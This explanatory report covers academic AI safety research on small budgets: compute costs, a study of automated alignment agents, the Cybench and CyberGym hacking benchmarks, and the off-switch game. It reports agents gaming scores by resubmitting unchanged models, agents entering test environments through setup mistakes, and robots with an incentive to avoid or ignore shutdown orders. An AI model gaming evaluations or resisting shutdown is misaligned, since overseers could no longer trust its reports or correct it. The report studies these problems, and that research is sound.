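# Academic AI safety research with little computing power and money

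## What university researchers lack, and what different kinds of research cost

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes testing systems for dangerous abilities, looking for ways to make them resist manipulation, studying their inner workings to explain their behavior, and developing mathematical theory. Universities, government institutes, non-profit groups and the companies that build the leading systems all do this research. Work counts as academic if people employed or enrolled at a university led it, even if others took part.

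University groups publish much of the field's research but own very little of its computing hardware. They have little money to rent more, and they cannot inspect the internals of the leading commercial models. How much these limits matter depends on the kind of research. A proof costs little more than the researcher's salary, while training a leading model from scratch costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

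### Training a model, running it and getting hold of it

A chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Training means feeding the model text and adjusting its weights so that its predictions improve.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Most of it comes from GPUs, processors that do many simple calculations at once, and it is measured in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of the word: the total number of operations an experiment uses, and the number of operations per second that the available hardware can do. A university group with a few GPUs can reach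 a fairly high total by running them for weeks, but running them longer would not let it test a new way of splitting one model across a thousand processors.

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The weights start out random, and the model learns from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further, much cheaper training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as refusals of dangerous requests. Running a model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. Much safety research needs only inference. For example, a researcher can test whether a model will help with a cyberattack by prompting it many times and grading the answers.

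What a researcher can do also depends on who holds the model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, inspect it and alter it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders send it requests through an API, an interface for exchanging data between programs. The developer decides what the API returns, which is usually text and little information about the model's internal computation. Even a university with the money for a thousand GPUs could not inspect a closed model's internals.

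### The arithmetic of a training run

A short formula gives a good estimate of what training takes:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Processing the token takes about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. Running a finished model skips the adjustment, so it takes about a third as many operations per token.

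A modern data-centre GPU has an advertised peak near 10¹⁵ operations per second, but processors spend much of their time waiting for data. If four of these GPUs each reach 40% of that peak, together they do 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ in a day. Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which the four GPUs finish in about 21 hours.

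The same four GPUs would need about 2,000 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, a useful marker for frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than this, so the largest may have used more. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that some of the models below 10²⁶ set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits fast progress in algorithms. Anthropic has clarified that the count covers reinforcement learning (later training by trial and reward) as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Training a model with a tenth of 10²⁶ operations would still take four GPUs two centuries, and a company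 would need about 29,000 GPUs to finish 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days.

The one fairly firm dollar figure comes from Anthropic, which told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports from an annual survey of American computing departments that a department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on all research in the latest year. Training one mid-sized commercial model from early 2025 could therefore cost most of what such a department spends on research in a year.

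Fine-tuning takes relatively little computation. A half-hour experiment on a single modern GPU uses about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, so 10²⁶ operations would be enough for about 140 million such experiments.

### What academics had to work with in 2024

No census of university GPUs exists. The most widely used evidence comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a survey by a group at Brown University. Over three weeks in April 2024, the group asked academic AI researchers what hardware they could use for a single project. Fifty people at 35 institutions in several countries answered, about 60% of them PhD students. The sample is small, and because the group recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, people with a grievance about hardware may well have been more likely to reply.

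The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-off researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Most relied on machines that their institution owned, and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. Lack of money was one reason, and the higher price of renting was another. A machine with eight A100s, then a common data-centre GPU, cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Only 10% reported access to the H100, the newest generation at the time.

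One respondent described waits of two to three days for a shared GPU, and others said the queues grew before conference deadlines. In 41% of cases, the institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of model that anyone there can train. Resources also varied widely between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming-grade GPUs in a desktop computer and no cluster, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s.

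Between 70% and 80% of respondents used this hardware for things like fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 57% used it to analyse models. Only 17% pre-trained models, all with under a billion parameters. Two thirds rated their access at 3 out of 5 or lower, where 3 meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted.

These figures are more than two and a half years old, but Allen and Taufer still use them in their November 2026 account of academic GPUs. A newer survey, CU Boulder Research Computing's *CU RESEARCH COMPUTING AI/ML SURVEY* (2025), covers only one campus.

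Khandelwal and colleagues then asked how long it would take to pre-train known models on such machines. Their main test case was Pythia, a family of open language models that the non-profit EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens each. They kept the original recipe and changed only how the hardware ran it. Some changes, such as compiling the model into code tuned for the GPU, speed up training with no drawback. Others save memory but slow the computation, such as discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, dividing the model's working data among the GPUs, or moving part of it to ordinary memory. They tried up to 22 combinations per set-up. The memory-saving methods often made training faster overall, because the freed memory let each GPU process more text at once. The best combination ran 4.3 times as fast as default settings on average.

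The table gives their best times on four GPUs, for three kinds of GPU. The last column shows the result of the formula above for four GPUs, each running at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Training run | Operations | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Four H100s | By the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 6 days | 3 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Pythia, 410 million | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 35 days | 12 days | 6 days | 6 days |
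| Pythia, 1 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 77 days | 18 days | 8 days | 14 days |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 485 days | 71 days | 31 days | 39 days |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 1,769 days | 170 days | 69 days | 94 days |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | | | | about 720,000 days |

The paper's title refers to the trade-off in training a 1-billion-parameter model. A group can buy four H100 GPUs for $130,000 and train the model in 8 days, or buy two RTX 3090 desktop GPUs for $4,000 and train it in 108 days.

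The times are probably optimistic, because Khandelwal and colleagues timed only a few training steps and extrapolated to the full run. Training the 1-billion-parameter model in 18 days on four A100s would require each GPU to run at about 98% of its listed peak throughout. EleutherAI's original run, which took three days on 64 GPUs, reached about 37%. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated 41 days with default settings, close to the 44 days that the formula gives for A100s at 40% of peak. A student planning such a run would do well to allow between 18 and 41 days.

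Even so, the result shows that academics can pre-train models of up to a few billion parameters, contrary to the common belief that they cannot pre-train anything. Doing so takes their whole allocation for a month or more and leaves no room for mistakes. But a controlled experiment needs at least two runs, one with the change under study and one without, and preferably several of each.

### Falling prices and a moving frontier

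Running a model of a given ability has become much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost of running all 198 questions once fell from roughly $59 to 8 cents.

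Falling prices help safety researchers who study abilities that models have had for a while. A student can now cheaply repeat an experiment hundreds of times on a model as capable as the best of early 2025. But much safety research concerns the newest models, because new abilities and kinds of misbehaviour appear there first. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Researchers who always test the latest model therefore pay the higher price each time.

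Other measures show prices falling much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length before answering use more tokens, and token use rose faster than token prices fell. The results probably differ partly because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data also changes Zhu's index by 0.49 log points a year, so neither study's figure should be treated as precise. But a group that wants to study how current agents work through long tasks should budget for Zhu's flat cost per task rather than a 13-fold discount.

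None of these figures covers training. Better algorithms lower the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability, and academics benefit when the methods are public. But according to a figure Allen and Taufer cite, the number of operations used to train notable models has doubled about every five months, which is roughly a fivefold increase each year. Four GPUs were already far short of what such training required in 2024, and the gap has grown since.

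### Whether compute is the main constraint

The argument that university researchers lack computing power is based on how few large models they now make. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and picked out those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Academic labs made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, companies alone made 16 and academic institutions alone made one. Allen and Taufer report that Epoch AI could not identify any notable model from academia in 2024.

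Besiroglu and colleagues also counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers published from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. A 10% rise in such words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%. Academics turned instead to models that companies had released. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the number of papers studying Google's open model BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

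This is a correlation, and word counts measure compute only roughly. Besiroglu and colleagues list other reasons for the divide. Large clusters need dedicated engineers, and a PhD student usually works alone or in a small team. Companies can profit from small improvements in a well-explored area, where scientists would learn little. Some academics may have left such areas because the work had become dull.

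The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, reached the opposite conclusion. It surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers and found that they worried more about talent than about compute. More of them named talent as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra money and as a limit on what they chose to pursue. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Academics spent less than industry researchers but reported similar levels of hardware use, and most did not see compute as a major reason to leave for a company. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues analyzed the same survey, counting more than 500 American participants, and also found little difference between universities and industry.

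The fieldwork for CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* took place in June and July of that year, some months before ChatGPT appeared and drew much of the field towards large language models. Even then, the heaviest users of compute were the most worried about it, and academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs were outgrowing their access. If more academics have become heavy users since, the ranking of talent above compute may have changed.

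The two studies could also detect different things. A researcher who gave up training large models in 2019 and began analysing BERT could truthfully tell CSET that compute seldom gets in the way, while Besiroglu and colleagues would count the same researcher as part of the retreat. Both findings can therefore be right, and which one applies to a safety project depends mostly on whether the project involves pre-training. Compute is clearly the limit for research on how the data or methods of pre-training shape a model's later behaviour. Four GPUs are plenty for fine-tuning an open model with a few billion parameters, and the shortage there is of people with good ideas and the time to test them.

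### When AI agents do the experiments

AI agents may be easing that shortage of people. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps on its own, writing and running code as it goes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned such agents to fix misbehaviour in small open-weight models. The team came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley, but each experiment used hardware a university could afford.

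They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief). The models they tried to fix had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure in parallel. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A separate monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, an evaluator scored it, and the result went to a shared forum where the other agents could build on it. The cycle repeated for up to 48 hours.

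For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in safety research, 2.5 years on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. After 6.4 hours on average, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted one. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

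Chen and colleagues say the contest was uneven. The humans could not see how their idea performed and try again, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. The agents cheated in 2.4% of cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a better score.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding GPUs and monitoring, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200. If each agent has its own GPU, the run needs five GPUs for two days. That is about as many as a typical respondent had in 2024, though of a newer make. With those GPUs and $1,000, a PhD student could try more methods in a weekend than a lab group used to try in a year.

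Companies can do the same with a thousand times as many agents, and the agents run on a closed model that a university has to rent. Universities also can't do some of the work, because it requires early versions of Claude models that only Anthropic has. For example, Chen and colleagues had one Claude model fix an early version of a stronger one with about 2,400 training examples, and the fixed version came close to the released model's alignment score.

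This evidence suggests that people are still needed to decide what to measure. The agents were working to improve scores on existing benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that such benchmarks measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives reasons to worry about other failures. It argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor their human overseers notice, and leave everyone confident in a solution that does not work. Building good tests for failures that nobody can yet measure suits university researchers because it takes judgement and often very little compute.

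Safety experiments may not always need so little computing power. Thirty minutes on one GPU is enough to study a 2-billion-parameter model that flatters its users. But Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when an agent has worked for days on a real task, and that researchers will need many such runs to see them reliably. A group that queues its jobs on four GPUs would then have to wait for results again.

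## Benchmarks from Stanford and Berkeley that measure hacking ability

A model that can find and use flaws in software can help people defend computer systems or attack them. Developers therefore measure this ability before releasing a model, to help decide what safeguards it needs. Two of the benchmarks they have used are Cybench, released at Stanford in August 2024, and CyberGym, released at the University of California, Berkeley in June 2025. The best models failed about four in five of each benchmark's tasks when it came out, but by late 2026 the best models could solve nearly all of them.

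### Cybench: puzzles from hacking competitions

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four recent capture-the-flag competitions. Organisers hide a secret string of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program, website or encrypted file, and teams race to retrieve it. The Stanford team chose competitions for professionals because earlier benchmarks had used puzzles for school and university students. Sixteen of the tasks involve cryptography and eight involve web security. Others require working out what a program does without its source code, or recovering hidden data from files.

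An agent gets a short description and usually some files, and works in an isolated environment with standard security tools. It types a command, reads the output and decides what to try next. A program scores the agent's submitted answer as one if it matches the real flag and zero if it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also broke the tasks into smaller questions with fixed answers, such as which file contains the flaw, to see how far an agent got before it failed.

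Cybench rates each task's difficulty by its first solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original competition. The easiest task took 2 minutes and the hardest took 24 hours and 54 minutes. This measure is more objective than the points that organisers assign in advance, but still rough. The researchers copied most of the times from leaderboards and automatic announcements, and estimated two. The competitions also drew different teams, so a 40-minute task in one competition may be harder than a 40-minute one in another.

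Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, giving each one attempt per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks, 7 of 40 (17.5%), followed by GPT-4o with 5. First solve time predicted the results well. Together, the models solved 8 of the 11 tasks that the fastest team had finished within about 11 minutes, and none of the other 29.

These scores probably understate what the models could do, because an agent could take only 15 steps and see only the last three. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes later ran Cybench on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their own agent software and up to 100 steps. The model averaged 26.5% and solved a task with a first solve time of 75 minutes.

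### CyberGym: flaws in real software

Capture-the-flag puzzles contain deliberately planted flaws, typically in a few short files. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,507 accidental flaws from 188 open-source projects. The median task involves about 390,000 lines of code.

The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds many random inputs to open-source programs and records which inputs cause crashes. Most are errors in how a program handles memory, and the software's maintainers had fixed all of them at least three months before the Berkeley team used them. For each flaw, OSS-Fuzz had an input that triggers it, and the team found the exact code change that fixed it.

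In the main version of the test, an agent gets the code from just before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. A program then runs this input on the code from before and after the fix, and the agent succeeds if only the old version crashes. Running both versions helps rule out inputs that trigger a different flaw, since those may crash the new version too.

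Wang and colleagues vary the difficulty by changing how much they tell the agent. At level 0, it gets only the code. Level 1, the main version, adds the description. Level 2 adds details of where the program crashes, and level 3 adds the fix. GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of the tasks at level 0 and about 9% at level 1, and did better still at levels 2 and 3.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the full set, at 17.9%. On a random sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 reached 22.0% when it reasoned at length but only 7.7% with minimal reasoning. Three models that other groups had fine-tuned for ordinary programming solved 2% or less.

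Some of the agents' inputs still crashed the latest versions of the programs, which led the team to nine flaws that nobody had reported. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the current code of 431 projects, and confirmed 25 more. GPT-5 found 22 of these and GPT-4.1 found 7, with 4 in common. GPT-5 had also done better on the benchmark, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence that models with higher scores are generally better at finding new flaws.

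### How quickly the scores rose

Developers began to publish results on both benchmarks in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Wang and colleagues list system cards or technical reports with CyberGym results for four Claude models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu AI's GLM. The *CyBench* page on LLM Stats, a leaderboard site, shows scores of 39% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking and 100% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The *Cybench* page from Princeton HAL, a university project that evaluates agents, covers nine agents.

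A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Cybench was saturated by early 2026. The website AI World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the tasks within 30 tries each, and that Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" in its system card. Mythos Preview then solved every task on the first attempt. Anthropic's results cover only 35 of the 40 tasks because of limits in its infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues had hoped Cybench would stay relevant for years, but it was saturated after about 18 months.

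Scores on CyberGym rose even faster. Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, ten months after the benchmark came out. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic gave the model one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. By June, LLM Stats listed GPT-5.5 at 81.8% and the open-weight GLM-5.1 at 68.7%. Several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post on depthfirst's company blog. Better agent software and longer runs probably explain part of the rise.

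The main version of CyberGym is therefore close to saturated too. Its practical maximum may be below 100%, because Wang and colleagues found that 4% of a sample of the descriptions they had kept lacked the information needed to locate the flaw.

Saturation matters for safety because these tests are most informative when a model fails them. In 2024, a low score on Cybench was evidence that a model could not do the work of a skilled professional hacker. A perfect score shows that a model can solve 40 particular puzzles, but not how much more it can do. Epoch AI gives the example of Mythos Preview, which was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits (working attacks). Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models were close to saturated, which helped hide this difference.

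Several harder tests have followed. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which received money from the University of California's Noyce Initiative, covers the whole process from finding a flaw to fixing it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure whether an agent can build a full exploit. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), companies have also joined in, including the security firm Wiz and the evaluation firm Vals AI.

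Some of the replacements may not last long either. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs, the top nine models in early November all scored between 74% and 81%. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends going beyond puzzles and undefended systems to environments with active defenders. Building these environments would take more work than collecting puzzles, because the defenders have to behave realistically and every agent has to face a comparable defence.

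### What a run costs, and what the tasks cost to make

Running either benchmark once is within reach of most university groups. Zhang and colleagues published limits on steps and tokens, which give a maximum for Cybench in its original form:

input: 40 tasks × 15 steps × 6,000 tokens = 3.6 million tokens

output: 40 tasks × 15 steps × 2,000 tokens = 1.2 million tokens

LLM Stats lists GPT-5.5's price as $5 per million input tokens. Assuming output tokens cost six times as much, the run would cost at most $18 + $36 = $54.

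Current agents take many more steps and process far more text. On CyberBench, Vals AI found that GPT-6 Sol used 3.5 million tokens and cost $1.34 per task, while the top-ranked model, Wonder, used 12.5 million tokens and cost $3.66. If tasks in the university benchmarks cost about the same, attempting every task once would cost $54 to $146 for Cybench and $2,000 to $5,500 for CyberGym.

Wang and colleagues put the cost of a full CyberGym run in 2025 at about $3,000, or $2 a task. The cost of testing a leading model has therefore changed little, which fits Zhu's finding that the price per completed task has stopped falling. A group that does not need the best model can pay much less. GPT-6 Luna cost 13 cents a task on CyberBench and scored 76%, compared with 80% for Wonder. At that price, a full CyberGym run would cost about $200.

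Making the tasks is much more expensive, because it requires people who understand computer security. Cybench has 27 authors and credits 20 of them with work on a stated number of tasks, usually four or fewer. For each task, the team had to get the original puzzle running, write a script that solves it, and divide it into smaller questions. They also had to inspect the agents' runs by hand, because agents twice got in through mistakes in the test environment instead of solving the puzzle. The paper doesn't give the total hours, but even ten hours a task would come to 400 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues used for a human researcher, that would be $60,000, or about a thousand times the cost of a run.

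CyberGym's six authors produced 38 times as many tasks as the Stanford team by automating most of the work. They used GPT-4.1 to discard flaws with uninformative records and to turn the maintainers' notes into descriptions. Two of them then checked a sample of 300 by hand. This was possible only because Google had spent years finding the flaws, volunteers and companies had fixed them, and an earlier research project had packaged most of them in a form others could run. A university group that wants to test an ability with no such archive would have to do more of the work itself, as the Stanford team did.

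### Whether a hacking test measures safety

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with safety benchmarks in general. If more capable models automatically do better on a safety test, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, led the study, with co-authors at several universities.

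To find out which benchmarks have this problem, they took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 tests of general ability, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most:

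capabilities score of model *i* = w₁B*ᵢ*₁ + w₂B*ᵢ*₂ + … + w₁₂B*ᵢ*₁₂

Here B*ᵢ*₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. It is 100% when the rankings are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other.

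About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Benchmarks of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, had correlations with capability between −28% and −43%. The correlation for sycophancy was −67%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

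The study did not include Cybench or CyberGym, but it did include a test of hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, on which knowing less counted as safer. Its correlation with capability was −86%, one of the strongest in the study. This doesn't count against the test, because a test of a dangerous ability is supposed to show when models become more dangerous. Ren and colleagues make the same point and conclude that such tests are generally not prone to safetywashing. A company can hardly present a higher hacking score as evidence that its model is safer.

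A separate hacking test is still useful even though general ability predicts hacking knowledge this well. Decisions about safeguards depend on what a model can do, and a correlation between rankings shows only which models are better. The prediction can also fail for particular models. The programming models that scored 2% or less on CyberGym had done well on SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing ordinary software problems.

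A greater risk is that people will use hacking tests to build better hacking models. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on models trained for cybersecurity, describes a 200-task sample of CyberGym intended for use during development, when running all 1,507 tasks at every stage would take too many resources. Such models can help defenders, but their skills are also useful for attacks.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their benchmark could speed up the development of stronger hacking agents. They released it anyway, arguing that similar tools were already public, that defenders would benefit, and that governments needed better evidence. They also pointed out that agents could not yet complete difficult tasks. That last reason no longer holds, so deciding whether to release a new benchmark is harder today.

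### Resources, access and users

Both teams queried closed models through APIs and needed no special access to any model. The Stanford team used a hosting company to run its open-weight models, while the Berkeley team hosted some models itself. The Berkeley team's experiments used 1,000 hours of H100 time in total, which four H100s could supply in about ten days.

Researchers can no longer test every leading model through ordinary API access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to participants in Project Glasswing, so most academics could not run their own benchmarks on it. All seven CyberGym scores that LLM Stats listed in June 2026 came from the models' developers. That month, CyberGym co-author Dawn Song announced a Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory to provide public, reproducible measurements. Backlist's *GPT-5.5-Cyber gets a real benchmark* (2026) reproduces the post announcing it.

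| | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Stanford University | University of California, Berkeley |
| Authors | 27 | 6 |
| Computing | Models ran on outside companies' servers | One server with 192 processor cores, about 10 terabytes of storage and 1,000 H100 hours |
| Money | Funding from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder | Part-funded by the US National Science Foundation; more than $40,000 in API credits |
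| Model access | APIs for five closed and three open-weight models | APIs for closed models; some models hosted by the team |
| Users | Anthropic, xAI, the US and UK AI safety institutes, Princeton | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI |

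## Theory that needed little computing: the off-switch game and direct preference optimization

Some safety research starts with a proof, which needs no GPUs. Two university examples are the off-switch game, which a Berkeley group published in 2016, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which a Stanford group published in 2023. The off-switch game is a mathematical argument about when an AI system would let people turn it off. DPO is a method for training language models on human preferences, and companies were using it within months of its publication.

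### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

An AI system with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being shut down even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what changes if the system is uncertain about what people want.

Their game has two players, a human and a robot, and one action that the robot could take. The action is worth U to the human, and U may be negative. The human knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot's goal is to get the human as much value as possible. It moves first and has three choices:

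- **Act** without asking, which is worth U.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Defer**: propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Writing E for the average over the robot's probabilities, the three choices are worth:

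acting: E[U]

switching off: 0

deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

The proof that deferring is never worse takes two lines. For any U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. So its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives, because it keeps the gains and avoids the losses.

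Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the value of the human's veto, which prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases.

The argument works only because the human's decision carries information about U. If lightning pressed the switch at random, the robot's expected value from waiting would be an average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't exceed the higher of the two. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a robot's goal so that it would accept shutdown, but at best this made the robot indifferent to being shut down.

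### How good the human's judgement has to be

People make mistakes. If the human in the example makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so deferring is worse than acting once e passes 0.4, which is also the probability that the action is bad. The two numbers match because the possible gain and loss are the same size. In that case, the robot should defer only if the human errs less often than the robot would by acting. A robot that is 95% sure of being right should stop deferring once the human errs more than 5% of the time, and one that is completely sure should stop deferring if there is any chance of human error.

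Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed the case where the human errs mostly when little is at stake and the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve. The robot then has more incentive to defer when the curve is wider and when the human's decisions track U more closely. Deferring is sometimes wrong. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

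In the Berkeley group's calculations, making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified made it more willing to defer but less useful. The loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The theorem requires the robot to have a correct model of what the human might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a single programming error can remove the guarantee. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. The human knows which case holds. One robot in ten has a wrong sign in its code, so it scores the −50 as +54. This robot expects the risky action to pay off in either case, so it ignores whatever the human tells it, including an order to shut down. In 5% of all games, the robot is faulty and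 the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the human's average payoff. Since no game can yield more than 2, that average is negative whatever instructions the robot gets.

Carey found that a robot hard-coded to obey the shutdown order does much better. The human asks for the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot does something else. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But the losses return if the faulty robot can find a way to act without ever receiving the order. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably help either. A large reward makes it shut down when it should be working, and a reward that exactly compensates it fails if avoiding the switch brings even a small benefit.

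This objection greatly narrows the theorem's guarantee. As Carey argues, an off switch is meant for when other precautions have failed, and a faulty model of human wishes is one of the most likely failures. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed misspecified models as a subject for future work.

Another assumption is that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it. The group worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and included Stuart Russell, one of the authors of the original game. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files on a computer that runs either an old or a new operating system. Only the human knows which system it is, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

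| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human's best rule is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. Even with a perfectly rational human, the best policy is for the assistant to run old-system code without asking and defer only about new-system code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

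One remedy is to tell the human everything the assistant knows, since Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is then optimal. But they also found cases where giving the human only some extra information, or letting the two exchange short messages, makes the assistant defer less often.

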